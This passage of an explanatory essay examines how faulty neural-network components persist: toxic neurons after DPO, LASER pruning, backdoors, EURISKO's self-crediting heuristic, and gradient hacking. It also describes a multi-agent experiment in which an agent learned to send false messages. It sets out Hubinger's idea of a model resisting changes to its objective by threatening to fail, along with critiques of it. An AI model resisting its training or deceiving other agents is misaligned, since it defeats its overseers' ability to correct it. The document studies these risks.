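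Dropout doesn't eliminate every kind of offsetting, since GPT-2 developed head 10.7 even though OpenAI trained it with dropout. This may be because the head's correction depends on the error being present. If dropout removes the copying signal, the model no longer predicts the repeated word, so the head has little to suppress. By contrast, the faulty contribution of −0.324 in the two-neuron network stays the same when the helpful neuron is missing. Dropout mainly discourages corrections that continue after the error is gone.

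### Toxic neurons after preference training

Researchers noticed bypassing while trying to make language models less offensive. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train GPT-2 medium to prefer non-toxic over toxic continuations of the same text.

They first looked for the source of the toxicity by training a simple classifier on the last layer's residual stream. It could tell toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy, and it gave them a direction that represents toxicity. They then searched the feed-forward layers for neurons whose outgoing weights point the same way. Many of these neurons promote insults or swear words. Subtracting one such neuron's outgoing weights, suitably scaled, from the last layer reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the direction does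 affect what the model writes.

DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, meaning the two pointed in almost the same direction. The toxic neurons responded less strongly to the prompts because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate them.

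Tiny changes can do this because they add up. Suppose a neuron responds strongly when its weighted input is above zero, and a toxic prompt gives it an input of 0.5. If 1,000 earlier neurons each lower that input by 0.001, it falls to −0.5 and the neuron's output drops to nearly zero, although its own weights haven't changed. The fault also remains in the network, and Lee and colleagues restored the original level of toxicity by adjusting only seven of the toxic neurons.

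#### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that lower activity in toxic neurons accounts for only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. They took four models before DPO and set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to its average level after DPO, changing nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, this should have removed most of the toxicity.

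| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

(The scores for GPT-2 medium differ from Lee and colleagues' because the two teams used different toxicity detectors.)

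The rest of the reduction came from across the feed-forward layers. Depending on the model, 52–58% of neurons ended up pushing less toward toxicity, or more against it, and the others moved the opposite way. Yang and colleagues sorted the first set into four groups by whether a neuron's outgoing weights point toward or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups together reduced toxicity by more than DPO did in two models and by slightly less in the other two.

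The fall in toxicity in that last result is unsurprising, because the researchers built the groups only from neurons that had moved in the helpful direction. The low shares for the toxic neurons are more informative, because the researchers chose those neurons by their weights, not by how they had changed.

DPO therefore bypasses the toxic neurons and also does something close to offsetting them, since many neurons that push against toxicity become more active. The earlier finding that the toxic neurons' weights barely change still holds, and Yang and colleagues confirmed it in all four models.

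Ordinary training may change weights more than DPO does. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its original predictions, and both teams think this penalty explains why the changes are so small and widely spread. Lee and colleagues also stopped training after about 6,000 pairs of examples. The toxic neurons helped GPT-2 predict offensive text from the web, so they weren't clearly faulty until DPO changed the objective.

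### Neurons and directions that lower test scores

Researchers have also improved finished models by deleting parts of them, which suggests at first that training leaves harmful components in place. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that strongly support a model's most confident answer. They scored each neuron by

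ŵ ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂w)(αŵ) dα

where M is the highest score the model gives to any token and ŵ is the neuron's actual weight. For a single weight, this integral is simply the amount by which M changes as the weight rises from zero to ŵ. The researchers then pruned the highest-scoring neurons in one layer, using ten examples of the target task to choose the layer and the number of neurons.

Accuracy rose on all six English multiple-choice tests in each of three recent models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 75.2% to 82.4% on yes-or-no questions about short passages, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 42.5% to 52.9% at sorting film reviews into five grades. Random pruning made almost no difference. But in some layers, pruning the highest-scoring neurons made the model worse, so a neuron with a high score isn't necessarily harmful.

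Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, separated "good" neurons, which raise the probability of the right answer, from "bad" neurons, which lower it. Silencing up to 100 bad neurons improved accuracy in three models by an average of 10.8%, 19.3% and 3.7%, relative to the original accuracy. But some neurons that were bad for one task were good for another. The labels describe a neuron's effect on a particular task, whereas a language model's training data contain many tasks.

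#### Why these parts may still help in training

A short calculation shows why a component that harms the training loss itself is unlikely to last. Multiply a component's output by a number m, which is 1 in the unaltered network. If v stands for its outgoing weights, the loss changes with m at the rate

dL/dm = v·∂L/∂v  (at m = 1)

Once training has converged without weight decay, every gradient is zero, and so is this rate. Weakening the component slightly then brings no first-order improvement. With a weight decay penalty of strength λ, training comes to rest when ∂L/∂v = −λv, which gives

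dL/dm = −λ‖v‖²

The rate is now negative, so the training loss would fall if the component were slightly stronger.

If a component adds directly to the model's final scores, the standard loss is a convex function of m, the multiplier on the component's output, ignoring the final normalisation. A convex function that is flat or falling at m = 1 can't be lower at m = 0, so switching the component off can't reduce the average training loss. For components that act through later layers, this guarantee covers only small changes in m. Real training runs also stop before they converge, which weakens the guarantee. Because it applies to the average over all the training data, a component may still do harm on many individual texts.

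The best-known example of improvement by deletion fits this prediction. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which removes the weaker singular directions from chosen weight matrices. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, reducing a single matrix raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%. But perplexity on the model's training data worsened from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0, depending on the matrix, so the removed directions had been helping with the training objective even though they lowered accuracy on the questions.

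Sharma and colleagues found that LASER helped most with facts that appear rarely in the training data. The answers it corrected were often common words such as "the" or "of". Used alone, the removed directions produced either such common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong country. The researchers describe the output of these directions as noise that drowns out weakly learned facts.

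Much of that noise is good prediction of ordinary text. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti prompted Pythia-1B with "Madrid is located in", LASER cut the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. But "the" is a reasonable next word, and the unaltered model continued with "the north of Spain". It also answered "Spain" when the prompt was "Madrid is located in the country of".

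For maths problems too, the benefit depends on the prompt. The table shows accuracy on school maths questions for prompts with different numbers of worked examples.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% | 72.2% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3 with LASER | 66.1% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with LASER | 46.1% | 50.7% | 55.9% | 53.8% |

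LASER helped both models with one or two examples but made both slightly worse with four or eight. This would be surprising if the removed directions were simply faulty.

Even on a test task, accuracy can rise without the loss falling. When GPT-J had to infer a person's gender from a short biography, LASER raised its accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. Only one experiment used the same task for training and testing. In it, a small transformer that plays the puzzle game Sokoban solved 53% of its puzzles with LASER and 50.7% without. Such agents learn to predict recorded moves, so the transformer could have solved more puzzles while predicting those moves less well.

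#### A fault relative to the data

Later work on LASER provides a way to calculate whether a direction is harmful for a given set of examples. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, use the derivative of the loss with respect to a direction's strength:

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀ G vᵢ

Here G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the direction's output and input patterns. If the derivative is positive, weakening the direction lowers the loss. (Their written rule for choosing matrices looks for negative values, which would be right only if L were a score to maximise.)

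Removing a component can lower the loss on one dataset and raise it on another. Suppose a matrix has directions of strength 1.2 and 0.2, which are exactly right for the training data, while the correct strengths for a new task are 1.2 and 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative for the weaker direction is 0 on the training data and 0.2 on the new task. Removing that direction lowers the loss on the new task by 0.02 and raises the training loss by the same amount. Gradient descent on the training data leaves the direction unchanged because it causes error only on the new task.

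Sreeram and colleagues computed these derivatives from only 100 examples of a target task, then tried reducing a handful of matrices, splitting each into blocks of rows. On GPT-J, this raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over eight datasets, compared with 8.2 for the original LASER, and the search was 52 times as fast. The advantage in accuracy comes from one small dataset, where the new method beat LASER by 24 points; on the other seven it was about 2.3 points worse on average. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tensor version of LASER that did 0.4% better than the original when it altered a single feed-forward matrix and 0.4% worse when it altered two.

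Sreeram and colleagues think 100 examples are enough because the adjustment mostly concerns the format of the questions and answers, which every example shares. If so, many of the "harmful" directions encode patterns that suit general web text but not the style of a particular test.

### Faults that training never activates

All these arguments apply only to components that affect the training loss. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training example receives no gradient, so training can't correct it or show that it is useful. The loss also doesn't measure what the neuron would do on other kinds of input.

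The clearest examples come from research on removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, studied image and speech classifiers with backdoors and found that some of the neurons responsible were inactive on ordinary inputs. Further training on clean data often did little to remove the backdoor, because it barely changed those neurons' weights.

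The fine-pruning defence against backdoors first prunes the neurons that are least active on clean data, then trains the network further on the same data. In the best cases it eliminated the backdoor and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4 percentage points. The further training matters because a backdoor can also use neurons that the network uses on clean inputs. Pruning by inactivity misses these neurons, but training can change them because they receive a gradient from clean data.

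Most current language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which never switch off completely. GELU's slope is close to 1 for a strongly active neuron, about −0.012 at an input of −3, and only about −0.000007 at −5. Yang and colleagues point out that these small values keep some gradient flowing to weakly active neurons. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, so even a very small gradient can produce a sizeable step if its direction is consistent. Gradients can therefore still change a nearly inactive neuron in a language model, unlike a dead ReLU neuron, but they may not repair the fault, because they come from inputs on which it doesn't appear.

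Weight decay shrinks a weight even when it receives no gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the length of training. With AdamW, a decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a weight with no gradient loses about 95% of its size in 100,000 steps. In a later round of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, it loses about 1%. A long first training run can therefore erase an inactive fault that was there from the start, while a short round of corrective training leaves it almost intact.

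## Whether a component that manipulates training could survive

Faulty components can persist when other parts offset them or when training never activates them. A component that manipulates training would have to keep its weights despite being active during training and raising the loss. Parts of some older learning programs came close to this, gaining influence while contributing nothing, because those programs credited each part separately.

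### Programs that credit each part separately

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat was running EURISKO, a program that searched for new ideas in fields from set theory to chip design. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new ones. Each heuristic had a score called its Worth. Lenat (1983) describes H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, which quickly reached a Worth of 999, at or near the top of the scale. H59 had discovered nothing, but it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture.

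EURISKO could delete heuristics that were merely useless. When it loosened another heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or" in its conditions, those conditions were met much more often, but the new version was never actually relevant, and the program deleted it. H59 did better because its Worth depended on a record that it could change. Every heuristic had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards, so Lenat eventually blocked their access to a small part of the program.

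John Holland's bucket brigade, another method of assigning credit, makes each rule pay for its influence. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes a system of rules that post messages, which can activate other rules. Rules bid for the right to act, and the highest bidders win. Each bid is

b = c · r · s

where s is the rule's strength, r measures how specific its conditions are, and c is a constant such as 1/8. A winning rule loses the amount of its bid, which goes to the rules whose messages activated it. It earns strength when its own message activates others, or when it is active as the whole system receives a payoff.

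Suppose rule C is useful only in a certain situation. A helpful rule brings about that situation and sends the message C needs, while a parasite only sends the message. If C fails to act, the parasite loses the strength it bid and gets none back. Suppose also that C has a steady strength of 200, that C and the parasite are equally specific, and that C acts after a share p of the parasite's messages. The parasite's gains match its losses when its strength is 200p. With p = 0.1, it settles at a strength of 20 and bids a tenth as much as C. Holland expects such a rule to become too weak to compete.

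Holland leaves aside the case where the parasite and the helpful rule are active at the same time. C's bid would then be split equally between them, so the helpful rule would receive half as much and both would settle at a strength of 100.

A harmful rule can gain more easily from payoffs that come from outside the system, because all the rules active at that moment get equal shares. Suppose four rules earn a payoff of 100, or 25 each. If a fifth rule interferes and lowers the payoff to 80, it still receives 16. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) call this a tragedy of the commons and attribute both it and EURISKO's trouble to a lack of property rights.

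The Hayek system is a collection of small programs that trade with one another. The programs bid for the right to act, and one acts at a time. The winner pays the previous winner, and no trade creates money. If the programs make only profitable trades, a new program can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns.

Baum and Durdanovic's system, Hayek, learned to solve almost all random block-stacking puzzles with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most eight. When they changed the auction so that higher bidders were more likely, but not certain, to win, the system never got beyond six blocks. In other runs they let programs create money, and the system learned to exploit this instead of solving puzzles.

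### Why a shared loss removes this opening

Training changes the weights of a neural network component only according to their effect on the loss, so the component has no separate score to inflate. H59 raised its score, called Worth, by changing a list of names, which did nothing to improve the conjectures. A change that doesn't affect a network's output doesn't affect the loss either, so the gradient doesn't favour it.

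The rule that lowered a payoff from 100 to 80 would also fare differently under gradient descent. If its interference has strength m, from 0 to 1, the payoff is 100 − 20m. Under equal sharing, the rule receives 16 at full strength and nothing if it does not take part. But increasing m lowers the payoff, so gradient steps that raise the payoff reduce m to zero.

The shared loss therefore plays much the same role as property rights in Hayek. It doesn't remove parts that contribute nothing, although weight decay shrinks them. A component that learns a function before others do can deprive them of gradient, as in Pinson's race between neurons, but it does this by lowering the loss.

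### Hubinger's proposal and Ngo's reply

Researchers call a model's deliberate manipulation of its own training "gradient hacking". EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture, in which an agent inside a larger network reshapes the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the parameters) so that training to reduce the loss also serves the agent's own objective.

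Hubinger (2019), in *Gradient hacking*, suggested that a model with such an objective could make changes to it costly. The model would check whether its objective was still intact and fail badly if it wasn't. The argument depends on three premises:

- Gradient descent is local, so the model doesn't need to move any minimum of the loss. A ridge near its current weights is enough.
- The gradient consists of partial derivatives, each calculated with the other parameters fixed. The check therefore stays in place in the calculation, and a change to the objective looks like a failure.
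- The model never has to carry out the threat. Hubinger accepts that if it did start failing, gradient descent would probably remove the check.

Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking* disputes the last premise. Suppose training is increasing some trait x because this lowers the loss, but the model fails once x passes a sharp threshold. For example, the loss could be ½(1 − x)², plus a penalty of 5 when x is above 0.5. At x = 0.49 the slope is −0.51, the same as without the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step takes x to 0.541 and the model fails.

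Ngo expects x to bounce back and forth across the threshold until something else changes. But if the threshold were perfectly sharp, exact gradient descent would keep moving x toward 1 after crossing it, because the slope on the far side is −0.459. Once x has crossed, the penalty adds to the loss, so gradient descent also adjusts any weight that controls the penalty's size to make the penalty smaller.

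Ngo also considers a penalty that grows gradually with x. Let q be the strength of the model's commitment to failing:

L = ½(1 − x)² + ½q²x²

∂L/∂x = −(1 − x) + q²x,  ∂L/∂q = qx²

If q stays at 1, x stops at ½ and the loss at 0.25, so the penalty holds the trait back. But the model then fails slightly all the time, and the gradient on q is 0.25. If training can also change q, it shrinks q toward zero, x rises toward 1, and the loss goes to zero.

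A penalty that only makes failure more likely has the same problem. Ngo argues that training in reinforcement learning depends on the rewards the model actually receives, so this penalty has no effect until the first failure. After that, it works much like the sharp threshold.

No single number in a real model sets its commitment to resisting training. Ngo thinks this commitment might be hard to remove from an intelligent, determined agent, because many slightly different versions of the agent might all agree that resisting was a good idea. A comment under *Gradient hacking* adds that training might not be able to weaken the commitment without also making the model less competent.

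Hubinger replied that the case to worry about is a deceptive model whose loss is already almost perfect. Training then creates no pressure to change the trait, and the model has to resist only random drift and the general biases of the training method. Ngo doubts that this case matters much, because advanced systems will face tasks too complex to do perfectly, and developers can keep setting harder ones.

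Whether the trait survives depends on how the loss changes with it, but both replies concern how low the loss is. A language model's loss never gets close to zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly, yet it may hardly depend on some traits, and Hubinger's reply is stronger for those. Even so, weight decay would wear away a commitment that did nothing to lower the loss.

There is little direct evidence on either side. A commenter on Hubinger's post trained a digit classifier to mistake one digit for another while keeping the gradients that would correct the mistake close to zero. Further training on correct labels still removed the error, though the commenter hadn't tried very hard to make it last. A review of the post argues that lasting gradient hacking would seem to need a self-correcting mechanism, since each update might slightly damage whatever protects the objective. *Towards evaluations-based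 safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls the abilities that gradient hacking would require "understudied".

### Five properties of gradient descent

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, goes further than Ngo. It argues that a gradient hacker probably couldn't form or last for long under ideal gradient descent, and bases this on five properties.

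| Property | Meaning | What it is supposed to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous and independent | Every parameter gets its own derivative at every step | A component that exempts itself from updates |
| Maximal | Each step follows the steepest descent | Accepting a loss in one place for a gain in another |
| Stateless | Each step depends only on the current loss | A higher loss now in return for a lower one later |
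| First-order | The gradient ignores interactions between changes | Threats that depend on several changes together |
| Infinitesimal | Only the slope at the current weights counts | Threats from a sudden rise in the loss nearby |

Hubinger and Conjecture both start from the fact that gradient descent uses partial derivatives, but reach opposite conclusions. The threshold example supports Conjecture, because a penalty that begins some distance from the current parameters doesn't affect the slope there. A penalty that already affects the slope can hold a trait back, as in Ngo's gradual case. But if that penalty is adding to the model's loss, the gradient also favours weakening the penalty.

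Suppose a gradient hacker H makes another part of the network, X, produce a wrong output. Conjecture argues that gradient descent corrects this by simultaneously changing H's internal workings, H's inputs, the connections from H to X, X's internal workings and X's outputs.

The corrections start together, but some may stop before they are complete. Suppose H has an internal strength h, a connection of strength c carries H's output to X, and X passes it on with strength e. If everything else in the network is right, the loss is ½(ech)².

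| Part | Start | Gradient at start | End of gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| H's internal strength, h | 1 | 0.25 | 0.866 |
| Connection, c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X's output strength, e | 1 | 0.25 | 0.866 |

All three gradients are positive, so all three strengths shrink at first. The weakest link shrinks fastest, and as it approaches zero, so do the other two gradients. Gradient descent therefore removes the connection, which disables H without repairing it and leaves most of H's strength in place. Conjecture, by contrast, claims that gradient descent removes every element of a bad circuit independently.

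### Whether gradient descent leaves any slack

Conjecture concludes that gradient descent leaves "no slack" for a gradient hacker to use. This is true of a component that only raises the loss, because weakening it always lowers the loss, but not of a component whose harm is offset.

To see why, add some useful work to the example of a gradual penalty. Suppose that the network also needs q to be close to 1 for an unrelated task:

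L = ½(1 − x)² + ½q²x² + ½(1 − q)²

Training now converges with x and q both at about 0.68 and a loss of about 0.21. The penalty pushes q down with a gradient of 0.318, and the useful task pushes it up by the same amount. Removing the component by setting q to zero would raise the loss to 0.5, even after x had adjusted. Training therefore keeps the component, which continues to hold x below 1.

Gradient descent allows a "trade" here, in which a component does good in one place and harm in another, because it adds up the gradients for both, and these cancel although neither is zero. Conjecture argues instead that gradient descent rules out such trades because it adds up the steepest descent directions for both.

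The trade would fail if the useful task and the penalty depended on separate parameters, because training could then keep the parameters for the task and remove those that cause the penalty. Large networks may often have enough parameters to separate the two, so the harm should last only where the network can't easily get the benefit without it. A component that makes this trade also lowers the loss overall, unlike the manipulative one that Hubinger's critics have in mind.

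Another component can also offset the harm, as in the two-neuron example. In that network, the faulty neuron also affected how the helpful one trained. Without the faulty neuron, the helpful one would have ended up contributing less. Steering another part's training is therefore quite ordinary and requires no goal or plan. It remains doubtful whether a component could keep doing this if nothing offset the harm it caused.

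Conjecture points out that genetic algorithms, which keep or reject altered copies of a whole network, would be easier to exploit than gradient descent. Suppose one copy has two changes, one that lowers the loss by 3 and one that raises it by 1. Strict selection would probably keep both, since the copy is better overall. Gradient descent would move toward the first change and away from the second, provided they involve different parameters.

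### Two copies of the same component

Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises an attempt by several researchers to build a gradient hacker by hand. They assumed that a network contained an honest part, which works on the training task, and a malicious part with its own objective. They found neither a good example nor a proof that none could exist.

In the comments, a reader suggested that redundancy could protect a malicious part. If two copies can each produce the same effect alone, changing one makes no difference, so the gradient on each should be close to zero. Gao replied that gradient descent doesn't change one weight at a time, and gave a short proof that this protection would defeat its own purpose.

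Let a and b be the outputs of the two copies, and let a function C(a, b) combine them into a signal for the rest of the network. To protect both copies while they agree, both derivatives of C must be zero wherever a = b. Now let the copies change together, and define g(x) = C(x, x). By the chain rule,

g′(x) = ∂C/∂a + ∂C/∂b = 0 + 0 = 0

for every x, so g is constant. Whatever the two copies output, the rest of the network receives the same signal as long as they agree, so the protected pair conveys nothing.

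For example, (a − b)² has zero derivatives wherever a = b, but its value there is always zero, so it doesn't pass on the copies' shared output. The average (a + b)/2 does, but its derivative with respect to each copy's output is ½, so training can change both copies. The proof assumes that C is smooth enough for the chain rule to apply.

The reader objected that two copies can be redundant without any part of the network comparing or merging their outputs. Each copy could spoil the network's answer by a different route, and the loss would be about the same whether one copy acted or both did.

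This objection shows that Gao's proof is narrower than it first appears, but it doesn't restore full protection. The reader's derivatives need to be zero only at particular settings, such as when both copies are fully active, and the proof doesn't rule that out. But we can still treat the loss as a function of the two outputs, L(a, b), even if no component calculates it. If the loss is 0 when both outputs are 0 and 1 when both are 1, and it changes smoothly in between, its two derivatives must add up to 1 on average as the outputs rise together. The copies therefore can't be protected at every setting and still affect the loss together.

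In a similar exchange under Ngo's post, a reader suggested that both copies could respond to the same internal signal. Ngo answered that gradient descent would then reduce the weights that produce this signal. Another reader asked how the second copy would arise at all, since it seems useless unless something deliberately designed it. Perhaps both copies first did useful reasoning and survived because they lowered the loss.

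### A comparison with selfish genes

Biology has clear cases of parts that spread at the expense of the whole. In sexual reproduction, an organism with two versions of a gene normally passes each one to half of its eggs or sperm. Some versions get into more than half, which biologists call meiotic drive. In mice, a group of linked genes called the t haplotype poisons sperm that don't carry it. The surviving sperm swim poorly, but the t haplotype still spreads because the competing sperm are dead.

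A gene can spread even if it harms every animal that carries it. For example, if a rare gene reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring instead of the usual 50%, but carriers have 20% fewer offspring, each carrier passes on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 copies for every 0.5 copies of an ordinary gene. The harmful gene therefore becomes 44% more common in one generation.

Gradient hacking could take two forms that resemble different biological conflicts. In one, training produces a model that has its own goal and works out how to protect that goal from further training. This is Hubinger's scenario, and its closest parallel is cancer, in which a line of cells escapes the body's controls and evades the immune system. In the other, some circuits persist because they happen to be hard to change, without any part of the network planning it. This is closer to meiotic drive.

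The comparison has an important gap, because gradient descent has no recombination. Recombination shuffles genes between generations, so a gene may not keep the same partners for long. In most cases, a gene therefore spreads best by working well with many different partners. Recombination also helps natural selection favor or remove genes according to their separate effects, although selection acts on whole organisms.

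Gradient descent needs less help with the second task, because it calculates a derivative for every parameter at every step. A driving gene also spreads by making more copies of itself than its rivals do, whereas a network component has no offspring. In these respects, the comparison with meiotic drive makes gradient hacking look more likely than it is.

But each derivative measures a parameter's effect given the current values of the other parameters. The same parameters normally stay together throughout training, so components can come to depend on one another's errors. Dropout discourages this dependence and is the closest equivalent to genetic recombination.

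### When parts have separate objectives

The case against gradient hacking assumes exact gradients, a single loss and training data that the model can't influence. Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows most clearly why the single loss matters. They trained simulated agents that moved around a grid and exchanged messages through a shared neural network. In two tasks, six agents had to cover the grid's free squares. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their assigned goals without blocking one another.

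The agents first learned to maximise their combined reward. The researchers then replaced one of them with an agent trained only on its own reward, and kept the others fixed. Gradients changed only the new agent's weights, but they included the effect of its messages on the other agents' actions. The table shows the average reward per agent.

| Task | New agent, no messages | New agent, with messages | New agent, after others adapt | Others, no messages | Others, with messages | Others, after adapting |
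|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a grid | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Covering half of a divided grid | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Messages raised the new agent's reward by 112–229% and lowered everyone else's. To find out why, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to decode the messages. The cooperative agents reported their surroundings truthfully, while the new agent sent false information about which squares it had covered. It learned to do this without being explicitly trained to deceive, from a reward that left out the harm to the others. Messages gave it no advantage in a version of the task where the agents weren't competing for the same squares.

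A single reward shared by all 16 agents would have included the other agents' losses. In the goal-reaching task, the total reward was about 438 without the new agent's messages and 171 with them. In the two covering tasks, the total hardly changed, because the new agent mostly took rewards that the others would have earned. Training on the total would therefore have discouraged the false messages in the goal-reaching task and encouraged them little or not at all in the covering tasks.

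The manipulation also depended on the other agents staying fixed. Once they resumed training, they recovered most or all of their losses, and the new agent ended up with less than it had earned without messages. This resembles Conjecture's point that the target of a harmful signal can learn to ignore it. But the new agent's own training appears to have stopped by then, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave to future work the case where both sides keep learning.
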